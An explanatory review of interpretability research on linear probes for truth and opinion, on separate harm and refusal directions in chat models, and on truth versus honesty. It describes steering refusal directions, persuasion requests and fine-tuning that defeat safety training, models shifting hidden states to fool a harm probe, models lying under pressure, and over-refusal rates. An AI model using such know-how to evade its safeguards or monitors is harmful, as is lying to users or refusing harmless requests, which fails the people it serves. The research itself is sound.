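H is entropy, scaled to be 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely. If a model gives 100% probability to "True" for half the sentences and to "False" for the rest, its average probabilities are evenly split, and the score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If it gives "True" 90% probability for every sentence, the two entropies cancel and the score is 1.

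The experiment departs from the definition in one respect, because Valer and colleagues put the question before the sentence, in the system prompt, and a cue such as "Truthfulness:" after it. The model therefore processes the sentence with the question already in context, so the state h(s) that the probe reads never occurs in the run that produces the answer. An accurate probe shows that the answer can be decoded from a state computed without the question, but not that the model uses that information to answer. Valer and colleagues made no interventions to test whether it does.

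### Tense, truth, language and opinion

Valer and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, on four datasets of 8,090 to 10,000 sentences each. Besides truth and opinion, the questions covered a sentence's tense (three possible answers) and its language (twenty). They trained the probes on 80% of each dataset. As a control, they trained the same probe on shuffled hidden states, so that each sentence's answer was paired with another sentence's hidden state.

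The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The probes read the middle layer of each model.

| Question | Model | Model against correct labels | Collapse score | Probe against model | Shuffled probe against model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Llama | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Tense | Gemma | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Truth | Llama | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
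| Truth | Gemma | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Language | Llama | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Language | Gemma | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Fact or opinion | Llama | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Fact or opinion | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The truth probe did almost as well as the tense probe. In Llama its divergence was 0.04, against 0.49 for the shuffled probe, so it reproduced both the model's top answers and its confidence in them. An ordinary linear classifier trained only on Llama's top answers agreed with them about as often as the probe did (0.93), but its divergence was 0.43. Gemma fits the weaker definition much better than the strict one, since its truth probe usually found the top answer but had a divergence of 0.42. One likely reason for this higher divergence is that Gemma's probabilities are more extreme than Llama's and so harder to match.

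Gemma's result for opinions is uninformative. With a collapse score of 0.91, the model gave nearly the same answer whatever the sentence was.

Llama's result for opinions shows that a linear probe can predict a model's wrong answers too. Llama scored 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the 0.64 from always choosing the most common label. But the probe matched Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. Against the correct labels, the probe also scored 0.63. The definition compares the probe only with the model, so a consistent mistake counts as much as a correct answer. For example, if a model called every hedged sentence an opinion, a direction for hedging would predict its answers very well. Similarly, a linear fit to moral verdicts would not be evidence that the verdicts were good.

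#### Layers and wordings

In Llama, the probes for language and tense did well in the early layers, while those for truth and opinion improved up to the middle layers. Gemma showed a similar pattern, except for opinions. The divergence often rose again in the last layers, so testing only those layers would make these questions look less linear than they are.

Changing the wording had little effect in Llama. Its truth probes scored 0.94 with the answer pair True/False and 0.93 with both Valid/Invalid and Yes/No. Gemma's probes scored 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 on the same pairs at the middle layer, but their scores differed more in earlier layers. When Valer and colleagues asked in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese about a sentence's language, Llama's probes scored between 0.90 and 0.98 and Gemma's between 0.51 and 0.65.

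These results show that the model's answers are linear under each wording, but they do not establish content independence. Each wording had its own probe, and the probes could point in different directions. The test sentences also came from the same collections as the training sentences, so the truth results do not show that one direction works across subjects.

#### Comparison with the original maps

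Valer and colleagues also built linear relational embeddings for the same questions. These performed about as well as the new probe only for truth, where they did slightly worse in Llama and slightly better in Gemma (0.92 against 0.90). In two other cases the map seemed to match the model but scored very low against the correct labels, because the answers were heavily biased towards a few words, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" for Gemma.

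Valer and colleagues conclude that the older method misses linear relations that theirs detects, but the comparison is uneven. Each embedding came from five examples, while the truth probe was trained on about 7,300 sentences. In four of the eight cases, the best value of the scaling factor β was 5, the largest they tried, so a wider search might have helped. The older maps' success on truth is still useful evidence because they involve no training.

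### Sentiment and stereotypes in the original dataset

Hernandez and colleagues included one clearly evaluative relation, from words to their sentiment, and seven that reflect stereotypes or associations with names. The table shows their results for GPT-J, averaged over 24 trials that each used a different set of eight examples. "Test subjects" is the average number of remaining subjects for which GPT-J gave the expected answer, and "even guessing" is one divided by the number of possible answers.

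| Relation | Examples in dataset | Test subjects | Even guessing | Faithfulness | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word to sentiment | 60 | 47 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Occupation to gender | 19 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Character trait to gender | 30 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Name to gender | 19 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Occupation to age | 45 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Name to religion | 31 | 17 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
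| Name to birthplace | 31 | 17 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The remaining relation, from university degrees to genders, has 38 examples but no result for GPT-J.

The score of 0.98 for occupations and gender is among the highest in the whole dataset, but it is based on about ten occupations per trial and two possible answers, and it includes only occupations for which GPT-J already gives the stereotyped answer. Guessing each answer equally often is a lenient baseline, because a map can do better by always giving the most common answer. Hernandez and colleagues plot a random-guess accuracy for each relation but don't print the numbers. In the 79 relations of Christ and colleagues, always giving the most common answer was right 30% of the time on average, compared with 42% for the maps their network produced for new subjects.

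Sentiment is the closest of these relations to a judgment, and its result is mediocre. Its faithfulness of 0.63 is well above guessing, but it varied considerably with the choice of examples (standard deviation 0.16). The capital map reached 0.88, even though it had 24 possible answers and sentiment had only three. Edits using the sentiment map changed the model's answer as intended 93% of the time, although the map often failed to predict that answer.

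For names and gender, the edits worked best on the initial embedding, before the first layer, when the state contains only what the model has learned about the token itself. This relation is more like a dictionary entry than a judgment about a described act, which the model has to put together from several words.

### All models or none

Llama and Gemma differed in both their linear-map test results and their answers to the same questions, whereas the all-or-none theorem of Marconato and colleagues concerns models with identical output probabilities.

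A simple case shows why such models share their linear relations. Let f(x) be the final hidden state after text x, and let g(y) be the vector for token y, so that the model gives y the score f(x)·g(y). If we replace every f(x) with A f(x) and every g(y) with (A⁻¹)ᵀg(y), where A is any invertible matrix, all the scores stay the same. The new model therefore behaves exactly like the old one, although its hidden states are different.

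Earlier work had shown that this is the only way two such models can differ, provided that their vectors have the same number of dimensions and fill the whole space. Now suppose that a relation is linear in the old model. If s is a text and sq is the same text followed by a question, this means that

f(sq) = W f(s) + b

Multiplying both sides by A gives

A f(sq) = (A W A⁻¹) A f(s) + A b

which is an affine map in the new model, with the matrix A W A⁻¹ and the constant A b. The argument also works in reverse, so neither model can have the property without the other.

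Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that have different numbers of dimensions and whose vectors do not span the space. The relation must then be limited to the parts of the hidden states that affect the next-token probabilities. If the last entry of the hidden state never affects any probability, for example, one model could store the wrongness of an act there and another could store its cube, and their outputs would not differ. A verdict that was linear in this entry in one model would not be linear in the other.

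The theorem preserves the existence of an affine map, but not the cosines between directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference vectors for morals and manners were (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.96. Some matrix A can turn them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is zero, without changing the model's output. Similar cosines in two real models must therefore have a cause other than the theorem, such as a shared architecture or training method.

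*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the KL divergence between their outputs is very small. It also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. The outputs of a base model and the chat model trained from it differ much more than in these cases, especially on requests that only the chat model refuses. The theorem also doesn't cover the middle layers, where Valer and colleagues found the clearest results for truth.

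Real models are somewhat similar in which relations are linear. Hernandez and colleagues ranked their relations by faithfulness in three models and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. A relation that is linear in one model is a good candidate for being linear in another, but it still has to be tested there.

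### No map yet from acts to verdicts

No published study appears to have fitted a linear relational embedding from acts to moral verdicts or from requests to refusals. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes refusal as affine, so the gap is limited to maps in the relational format.

For moral verdicts, the nearest equivalent is the Jacobian lens, which Liga and colleagues applied to eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. The lens multiplies a hidden state by an average Jacobian of the remaining layers and then applies the output matrix, which gives approximate next-word probabilities. Each layer has a single general-purpose matrix, which has not been fitted to acts and verdicts. Using the lens, Liga and colleagues could distinguish moral cases from cases of etiquette or prudence, even when the prompt asked only whether something was good or bad. They then removed the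 lens's direction for moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. This weakened the preference for the morally better act by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models, so the information about the kind of standard had a small effect on the verdict.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. The same caution applies to a linear relational embedding. It would matter more for acts than for countries if the model processes different kinds of wrongdoing in different ways.

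Researchers have used classifiers to study refusals. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of the input to predict whether a model would refuse a request or give in to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. The probes worked on test sets unlike their training data but did worse on long outputs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits a classifier at every layer to the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Whether the model uses the resulting direction is treated as a separate question.

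When there are only two outcomes, an affine map run forwards reduces to a classifier of this kind, so a relational map would mainly add the backward test.

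## From harmful requests to refusals

Recognizing that a request is harmful and preparing to refuse it are separate steps, but they coincide in most data because a well-trained model refuses mainly harmful requests. Arditi et al. (2024) reported that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models. Wollschläger et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several independent refusal directions. Neither study establishes whether such directions represent harm, refusal or a mixture, so neither can show whether the relation between harm and refusal is linear.

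### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two steps by comparing hidden states at two tokens. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the user's last word. They call the last token of the user's instruction t_inst, and the last token of the whole prompt, template included, t_post-inst. The model has read the complete request at both positions, and the template adds nothing about the request, so any difference between the hidden states must come from further processing.

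They used plain requests, without any attempt to trick the model, and looked for its mistakes. Refused harmful requests formed one cluster of hidden states and accepted harmless requests formed another. For each wrongly handled request, they then measured which cluster its hidden state h was closer to. With μ_RH for the center of the refused harmful cluster and μ_AH for the center of the accepted harmless one, one version of the score is

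Δ = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH)

Harmful requests that the model accepted should have a high Δ at a position that represents harm and a low Δ at a position that represents refusal.

| Wrongly handled request | Closer cluster at t_inst | Closer cluster at t_post-inst |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

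Hidden states group by harmfulness at t_inst and by whether the model will refuse at t_post-inst. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighboring tokens. Averaged over the middle layers, t_inst was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the correct side in every model they tested.

The paper raises an objection to its own interpretation. The clusters at t_post-inst might still reflect harm if the model had revised its judgment of the request by then and got it wrong. If it mistook a harmless question for a dangerous one, that mistake would both cause a refusal and place the hidden state among those of harmful requests. Clusters alone can't rule this out, so the main evidence comes from steering.

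For steering, Zhao and colleagues computed a difference of means at each position. The harm direction is the mean hidden state of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones at t_inst, and the refusal direction comes from the states at t_post-inst. In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

That low cosine depends on where in the model the directions are measured. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers, so one could find one direction or two depending on the layer. The choice of token matters just as much. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took both directions at the instruction token in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and obtained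 a cosine of 0.98. However, the examples used to compute the two directions overlapped, which nearly guaranteed a high cosine.

### The reply inversion test

Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. The harm direction might do this by making the model represent the request as harmful, or it might just be a second refusal direction. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues needed a question for which these two explanations predict opposite answers.

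Their prompt states what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Recognizing harm now calls for an agreeable word, and recognizing a harmless request calls for one that sounds like a refusal. They also ran the test on harmful requests, with the harm direction reversed.

| Request | Answer without steering | Answer with the harm direction | Answer with the refusal direction |
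|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The effect of the harm direction is hard to explain as refusal alone, because a direction that only made the model decline would not change its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction changes the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly leaves that judgment unchanged.

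The second half of that conclusion is weaker. The model already answered "No" for the cake, so a direction that pushed it towards the word "No" would also leave that answer unchanged. For the bomb, the refusal direction did change the answer, and taken literally, the model now called a request for a bomb harmless. Zhao and colleagues explain that the refusal direction triggers words that express refusal. This fits both rows of the table, but it also means that the unchanged answer about the cake is weak evidence about the model's judgment.

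A reader of their summary on an online forum made a related objection. The chart of results labelled the share of "No" answers a "refusal rate", but "No" is a valid answer to this question, and a model that refused would decline to answer. On this view, the steered model had failed to refuse, which might undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal.

The authors confirmed that the chart counted "No" answers. They replied that the "refusal direction" is named for its effect, which is to make the model produce refusal tokens, and that the particular tokens depend on the context. They hypothesize that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse with such tokens. The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt did not demand one of two words. The authors said the outputs could be mixed, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining, and sometimes still answering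 something like "No".

This exchange does not affect the result for the harm direction, because "Certainly" is not a refusal in any sense. But it narrows the claim about the refusal direction, since the test shows that this direction favors words of refusal, not that the model represents the act of declining separately from those words.

#### A replication with mixed results

Any large enough push might change a one-word answer, so the test also needs a comparison with random directions. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on two newer models, steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter version that gave all directions the same length and included random ones, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim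 on Qwen alone.

Evidence that does not depend on steering also supports the distinction. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by its cluster at t_inst. On requests that use persuasion to get past a model's safety training, the detector for Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect harmful requests. Training models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. A model's hidden states can therefore still encode that a request is harmful even when the model no longer refuses it.

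### How refusal depends on harm

Models accept some harmful requests, which have a high harm score p but a low refusal score r. These requests rule out an exact linear relation, r = ap + c, between the two scores, but a rough one could still hold for most requests.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what the refusal score depends on in OLMo-3-7B, using 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's money and one for help with keeping honest records of it. The experiment copied part of the internal state from one request's run into the other's. Copying only the component along the harm direction moved the refusal score 33% as far as a full copy did. Even in this model, most of the difference in refusal between two matched requests therefore came from something other than a single harm score.

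Reblitz-Richardson also copied components along directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text, but this wider moral content did not account for the gap. The study also tracked a second score for whether the model was about to approve or disapprove of something.

| Number of moral directions copied | Movement of the approval score | Movement of the refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
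| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The approval score kept rising and the refusal score did not, which suggests that refusal in OLMo uses a narrow harm signal. The evidence is weak, because there were only 42 pairs and a confidence interval for the contrast between the two scores (−0.07 to 0.39) included zero. OLMo is also a poor model for studying refusal. On a scale from household budgeting to money laundering, it refused only about 17% of the most serious requests.

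Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. At layer 12, the moral directions moved its refusal score by 0.85 of the full amount and its approval score by 0.79, while the harm direction alone moved refusal by 0.59. Llama's refusals apparently depend on much more than harm, so harm can have different weight in two models that both refuse harmful requests.

If the relation is linear, removing harm should also lower refusal as much as adding harm raises it. At layer 16 of Llama, the relation appeared to run only one way. Copying from the harmful request raised the refusal score by 0.142, but copying from the harmless one lowered it by only 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. Below layer 15, the score responded in both directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16, so later changes to the request's content come too late to undo it.

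In a reasoning model, refusal can also depend on text after the request. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it replies. When Reblitz-Richardson began that reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. A map from the request's hidden state alone could not predict those refusals, because the request had not changed.

The link from harm to refusal also forms largely in the later stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson computed the direction from harmless to harmful requests in the base version of OLMo, before any refusal training. Its cosine with the finished model's refusal direction was 0.155, about twice what comparable random directions produced. By contrast, the directions for moral text had already nearly reached their final pretraining form (cosine 0.999), and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees.

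Large cosines can arise by chance at the token where the model decides whether to refuse, because hidden states there vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions out of several thousand. The variation is this limited because most of the information at that token concerns the start of the reply. In OLMo, 5% of random directions with the same pattern of variation had cosines above 0.41. The measured cosine of 0.10 between refusing and disapproving is therefore small, and even a cosine of 0.3 there could easily have arisen by chance.

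### Kinds of harm and kinds of refusal

A harm direction that was independent of content would work equally well for fraud, violence and malware. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This makes sense if a model has to recognize many kinds of harm but refuses them all in much the same words.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked what remains of each harm category's direction after removing the part that all categories share. They built 100 matched pairs of requests for each of 11 categories. In one pair, the user wants a plan for a hidden indoor operation that grows either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. They computed a harm direction v_c for each category c and a general direction v_g from a mixture of all categories, then subtracted from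 v_c its component along v_g. The residual is at right angles to v_g. For example, if v_g were (4, 0) and v_c were (4, 3), the residual would be (0, 3).

In all three models that Park and colleagues tested, adding the residuals for hate or for adult content to harmless requests in the reply inversion test often turned "No" into "Certainly". If the general direction contained everything the model represents about harm, the residuals would carry only the topic, such as drugs or computers, and adding them would have changed nothing. The effects were smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation, and weak or near the baseline for the remaining categories. The order of the categories was almost the same in every model, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

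The residuals could also cause refusals, but not in proportion to judged harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate raised the share of requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made the model refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised judged harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. No single constant a can convert judged harm into refusal for both categories. Unlike the harm test, the refusal test also steered the template tokens at the end of the prompt, but this difference applies to both categories and can't explain why their order reverses.

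Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Every harm direction therefore also separates refused requests from answered ones, and only the choice of token distinguishes harm from refusal.

The residuals were at right angles to the general harm direction, but when Park and colleagues added one at a single layer, the hidden states in later layers usually moved towards general harm, and by more than adding random directions moved them. The later layers had turned a category-specific signal into a general one. A cosine of zero at one layer therefore does not rule out an effect in later ones.

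#### Fifty-five directions or one

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained linear probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B and found that nearly all the probes pointed the same way. To measure this, they stacked the 55 probe directions into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the amount of variation along each independent axis. The effective rank is the smallest number m for which

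(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

In every layer but one, a single axis was enough.

The experiment's design alone could produce this result. Each probe was trained to separate just ten harmful prompts from ten safe ones, and the safe prompts came from a different dataset and served as the baseline for all 55 probes. Any difference between the two datasets, such as prompt length or question style, would appear in every probe.

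Suppose, for example, that each of the 55 directions is the sum of a shared part of length 5, which reflects only the difference between the datasets, and a part of length 1 that is specific to one kind of harm. If the specific parts are all at right angles to one another and to the shared part, the squared singular values sum to 55 × (25 + 1) = 1,430, and the largest is 55 × 25 + 1 = 1,376. The first axis accounts for 96% of the total, so the effective rank is one even though the 55 kinds of harm have nothing in common.

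Several of their other results support the same conclusion. The probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on new datasets of harmful requests and ordinary mathematics problems. In one layer, the words that scored highest for data theft included "Fairfield", "Halifax" and "the". Some of the categories, such as tax planning and retirement planning, are harmful only in some settings.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a second probe on what remained. The second probe was still highly accurate, so the direction the probes agree on does not contain all the information that separates the two sets of prompts.

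Shah and colleagues also found little effect on behavior when they deleted all 55 directions at five layers. The share of safe replies to harmful requests went from 0.89 to 0.91. Steering along the dominant direction had much larger effects, so the model can respond to this direction, but the deletion provides no evidence that it normally needs the direction to refuse.

#### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

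Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as some questions about themselves. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared these refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Gemma-2-9B. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25, compared with 0.28 in the 2-billion-parameter version. Intervening on each direction mainly affected its own kind of refusal.

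This limits the finding that refusal directions stay the same across categories. The directions may be consistent across kinds of harm because the model treats all harmful requests alike, and may differ when the reason for refusing changes. But part of the difference could also come from the topic, since the experiment obtained each direction by contrasting one type of request with ordinary requests. Questions about the model differ from ordinary requests in both their subject and the response they get.

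### The form of the request

Harmful and harmless prompts often differ in grammar. Datasets of harmful requests consist largely of commands, such as "Write a tutorial", so a direction that separates them from other text might represent the command form rather than the harm. An experiment posted on an online forum tested this with 20 sets of four short texts. Each set combined two topics, a bomb and a candle, with two forms, a request for a tutorial and a plain statement of fact.

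The experimenter measured how far all 80 texts lay along a supposed refusal direction in nine models and used partial eta squared to compare the two factors:

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error)

SS stands for sum of squares, the usual measure of variation. The result is close to 1 when a factor accounts for nearly all the variation that the other factor doesn't explain. Across the models, it averaged 0.638 for form and 0.083 for harmful content. In 77% of the comparisons, the harmless version scored higher on the refusal direction than the harmful one, the opposite of what was expected.

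The forum post takes this as evidence that the refusal direction reflects grammar rather than danger. But the experimenter used a different method from Zhao and colleagues to find the direction, with no requests, only 15 pairs of stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and hidden states averaged over all their tokens. Some of the nine models had also never learned to refuse. Such a direction might well separate statements about oneself from instructions, as the post suggests, without revealing anything about the states in which a chat model decides how to respond.

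The experimenter tried to meet this objection with a second direction, the first principal component of the differences between harmful and harmless commands, rather than their average. Form still dominated, at 0.613 against 0.006. However, standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is the shift that all harmful requests would share. If the experimenter followed the standard method, this step removed the harm direction before the component was computed.

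The worry about form is still reasonable, even for better-constructed directions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, a request's position along the harm direction depended largely on the request's final token. The harm direction is especially vulnerable because researchers read it at that token. Matched pairs such as the cannabis and the tomatoes control for most of the sentence, and pairs that also end in the same word would control for the final token.

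### Refusal in other languages

Translating a request changes its wording but keeps its meaning, so it is a severe test of whether a refusal direction depends on wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. For each language, they computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, using only harmful requests that the model tended to refuse.

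The directions were roughly parallel across languages, and a direction from one language also worked in others. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B stopped it from answering any harmful requests in most languages. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well. The exception was Yoruba, in which the model answered 58% of harmful requests before the addition and 28% after it.

The experiment used the same requests in every language, so it shows that the refusal direction does not depend on language, but not whether it depends on subject matter. It also tests refusal more than the judgment of harm, because adding a refusal direction makes a model decline a Thai request whether or not the model represents that request as harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from different languages were most similar around layer 12, which is also about where Chua and colleagues found harm and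 refusal hardest to tell apart. The direction shared between languages in that model may therefore be a mixture of the two.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less reliably outside English because they separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly. They measure this separation with the silhouette score, which for one request is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to requests of its own kind and b is its average distance to requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means clear separation. In Llama, the average score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba, 0.24 for Thai, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.22 for German. Yoruba fits the explanation badly, since it had the second-highest score but by far the worst refusal record. In Gemma, the score for English was only slightly higher than for German (0.31 against 0.29).

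Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the experiment to three languages with much less training data, using Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English refusal direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.07 |

For English, the model answered 5% of harmful requests and the silhouette score was 0.36. Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. Here stronger separation coincides with more refusals, unlike in the earlier results for Yoruba.

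Directions from Bashkir and Tajik worked poorly in place of the English direction and had no measurable effect even in their own languages. This is expected if, in a language where the model almost never refuses, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly captures things other than refusal. Ivanova concludes that such directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language, but this is slightly too strong, since the reported figures show that the Tajik direction had a sizable effect in Belarusian. Universality is better described as a matter of degree, which depends on how well the model has learned to refuse in the language the direction comes from.

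### Training the two directions to move together

If a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, an obvious remedy is to tie the two directions together. Chua and colleagues do this by fine-tuning. At selected layers, let p be the cosine between the hidden state at t_inst and the harm direction, and r the cosine between the state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the model's training loss includes

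max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − r)

where m is a margin that both scores should reach. For a harmless request it includes max(0, p) + max(0, r), which penalizes any positive score. With a margin of 0.5, a harmful request with p = 0.6 and r = 0.1 adds a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. Chua and colleagues add similar terms for the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that a model can still react to harm that it recognizes only while writing. Further terms train it to refuse harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original.

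In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers (25 to 28) and stayed higher in later layers. It barely changed in earlier layers. The table compares the original models with versions trained on the same data by ordinary fine-tuning and by the new method. "Harmful" is the average share of disguised requests that got a harmful answer, and "unnecessary" is the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest, a test of over-cautious behavior.

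| Model | Training | Harmful | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 16% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coupled directions | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coupled directions | 13% | 3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models refuse more requests of all kinds, while coupling made refusals more selective. On CoCoNot, a second test of unnecessary refusals, the rate rose from 7% to 8% in Llama and fell from 9% to 4% in Qwen.

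The improvement does not show that refusal has become a linear function of harm. No term in the loss contains both p and r, so training rewards a model for having both scores high on harmful requests and both low on harmless ones, whether or not one causes the other. The method also needs an existing harm signal, and coupling helped much less when the model represented a disguised request as harmless throughout. Chua and colleagues report that someone with access to the weights can undo the coupling by further training.

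*LLM-VA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, starts from the same diagnosis. It finds that a model's decision to answer and its judgment that a request is safe lie along nearly perpendicular directions. The method calculates weight changes that align the two directions without fine-tuning, aiming to make the decision to answer depend on the safety judgment.

A harm direction that a probe can read may still be a poor training target. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) took models without a working refusal mechanism and trained them to lower the score that a harm probe gave to their outputs. When the probe stayed fixed during training, the models lowered the score by shifting their hidden states across the probe's boundary, and they still produced largely harmful text. Adding the same vector t to every state h changes the probe's score w·h + b by w·t, which can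 be enough to make every state count as harmless. But differences between states stay the same, because (h₁ + t) − (h₂ + t) = h₁ − h₂, so a new probe could still tell harmful text from harmless text along the old direction.

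## From true statements to honest assertions

Truth is a property of a statement, while honesty requires a speaker to believe what they assert. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if every statement it makes is true, honest if it believes every statement it makes, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still make false statements. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a football referee wrongly believes that a bribe was paid, distrusts the linesman and makes a wrong offside call, which is honest but not truthful. A speaker can also be dishonest while saying something true, if they believe it is false.

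Truth and honesty coincide in most data, much as harm and refusal do, because a well-trained model mostly says true things that it also believes. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early work on reading and steering honesty, divides false outputs into failures of knowledge and failures of honesty. Telling them apart requires a separate measure of belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked a model the same question several times in a neutral way and counted a consistent answer as its belief. They then compared this belief with what the model said when a prompt pressured it to lie. Across 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In the experiments below, too, "belief" means roughly what a model says when it has no reason to lie.

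### Why agreement needs a feature of its own

For a given claim, let b be 1 if the model believes it and 0 if the model believes the opposite. Let a be 1 if the model asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it. The model is honest when a = b. Suppose its hidden states contain one direction for b and another for a. A linear probe that uses only these two features computes w₁b + w₂a + c. To detect honesty, this value must be positive when a = b and negative otherwise.

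| Belief b | Assertion a | Honest? | Inequality the probe must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | c > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | No | w₁ + c < 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | w₂ + c < 0 |

Adding the two inequalities for honest cases gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the two for dishonest cases gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold works. If the four cases are equally common, such a probe can get at most three of them right, an accuracy of 75%.

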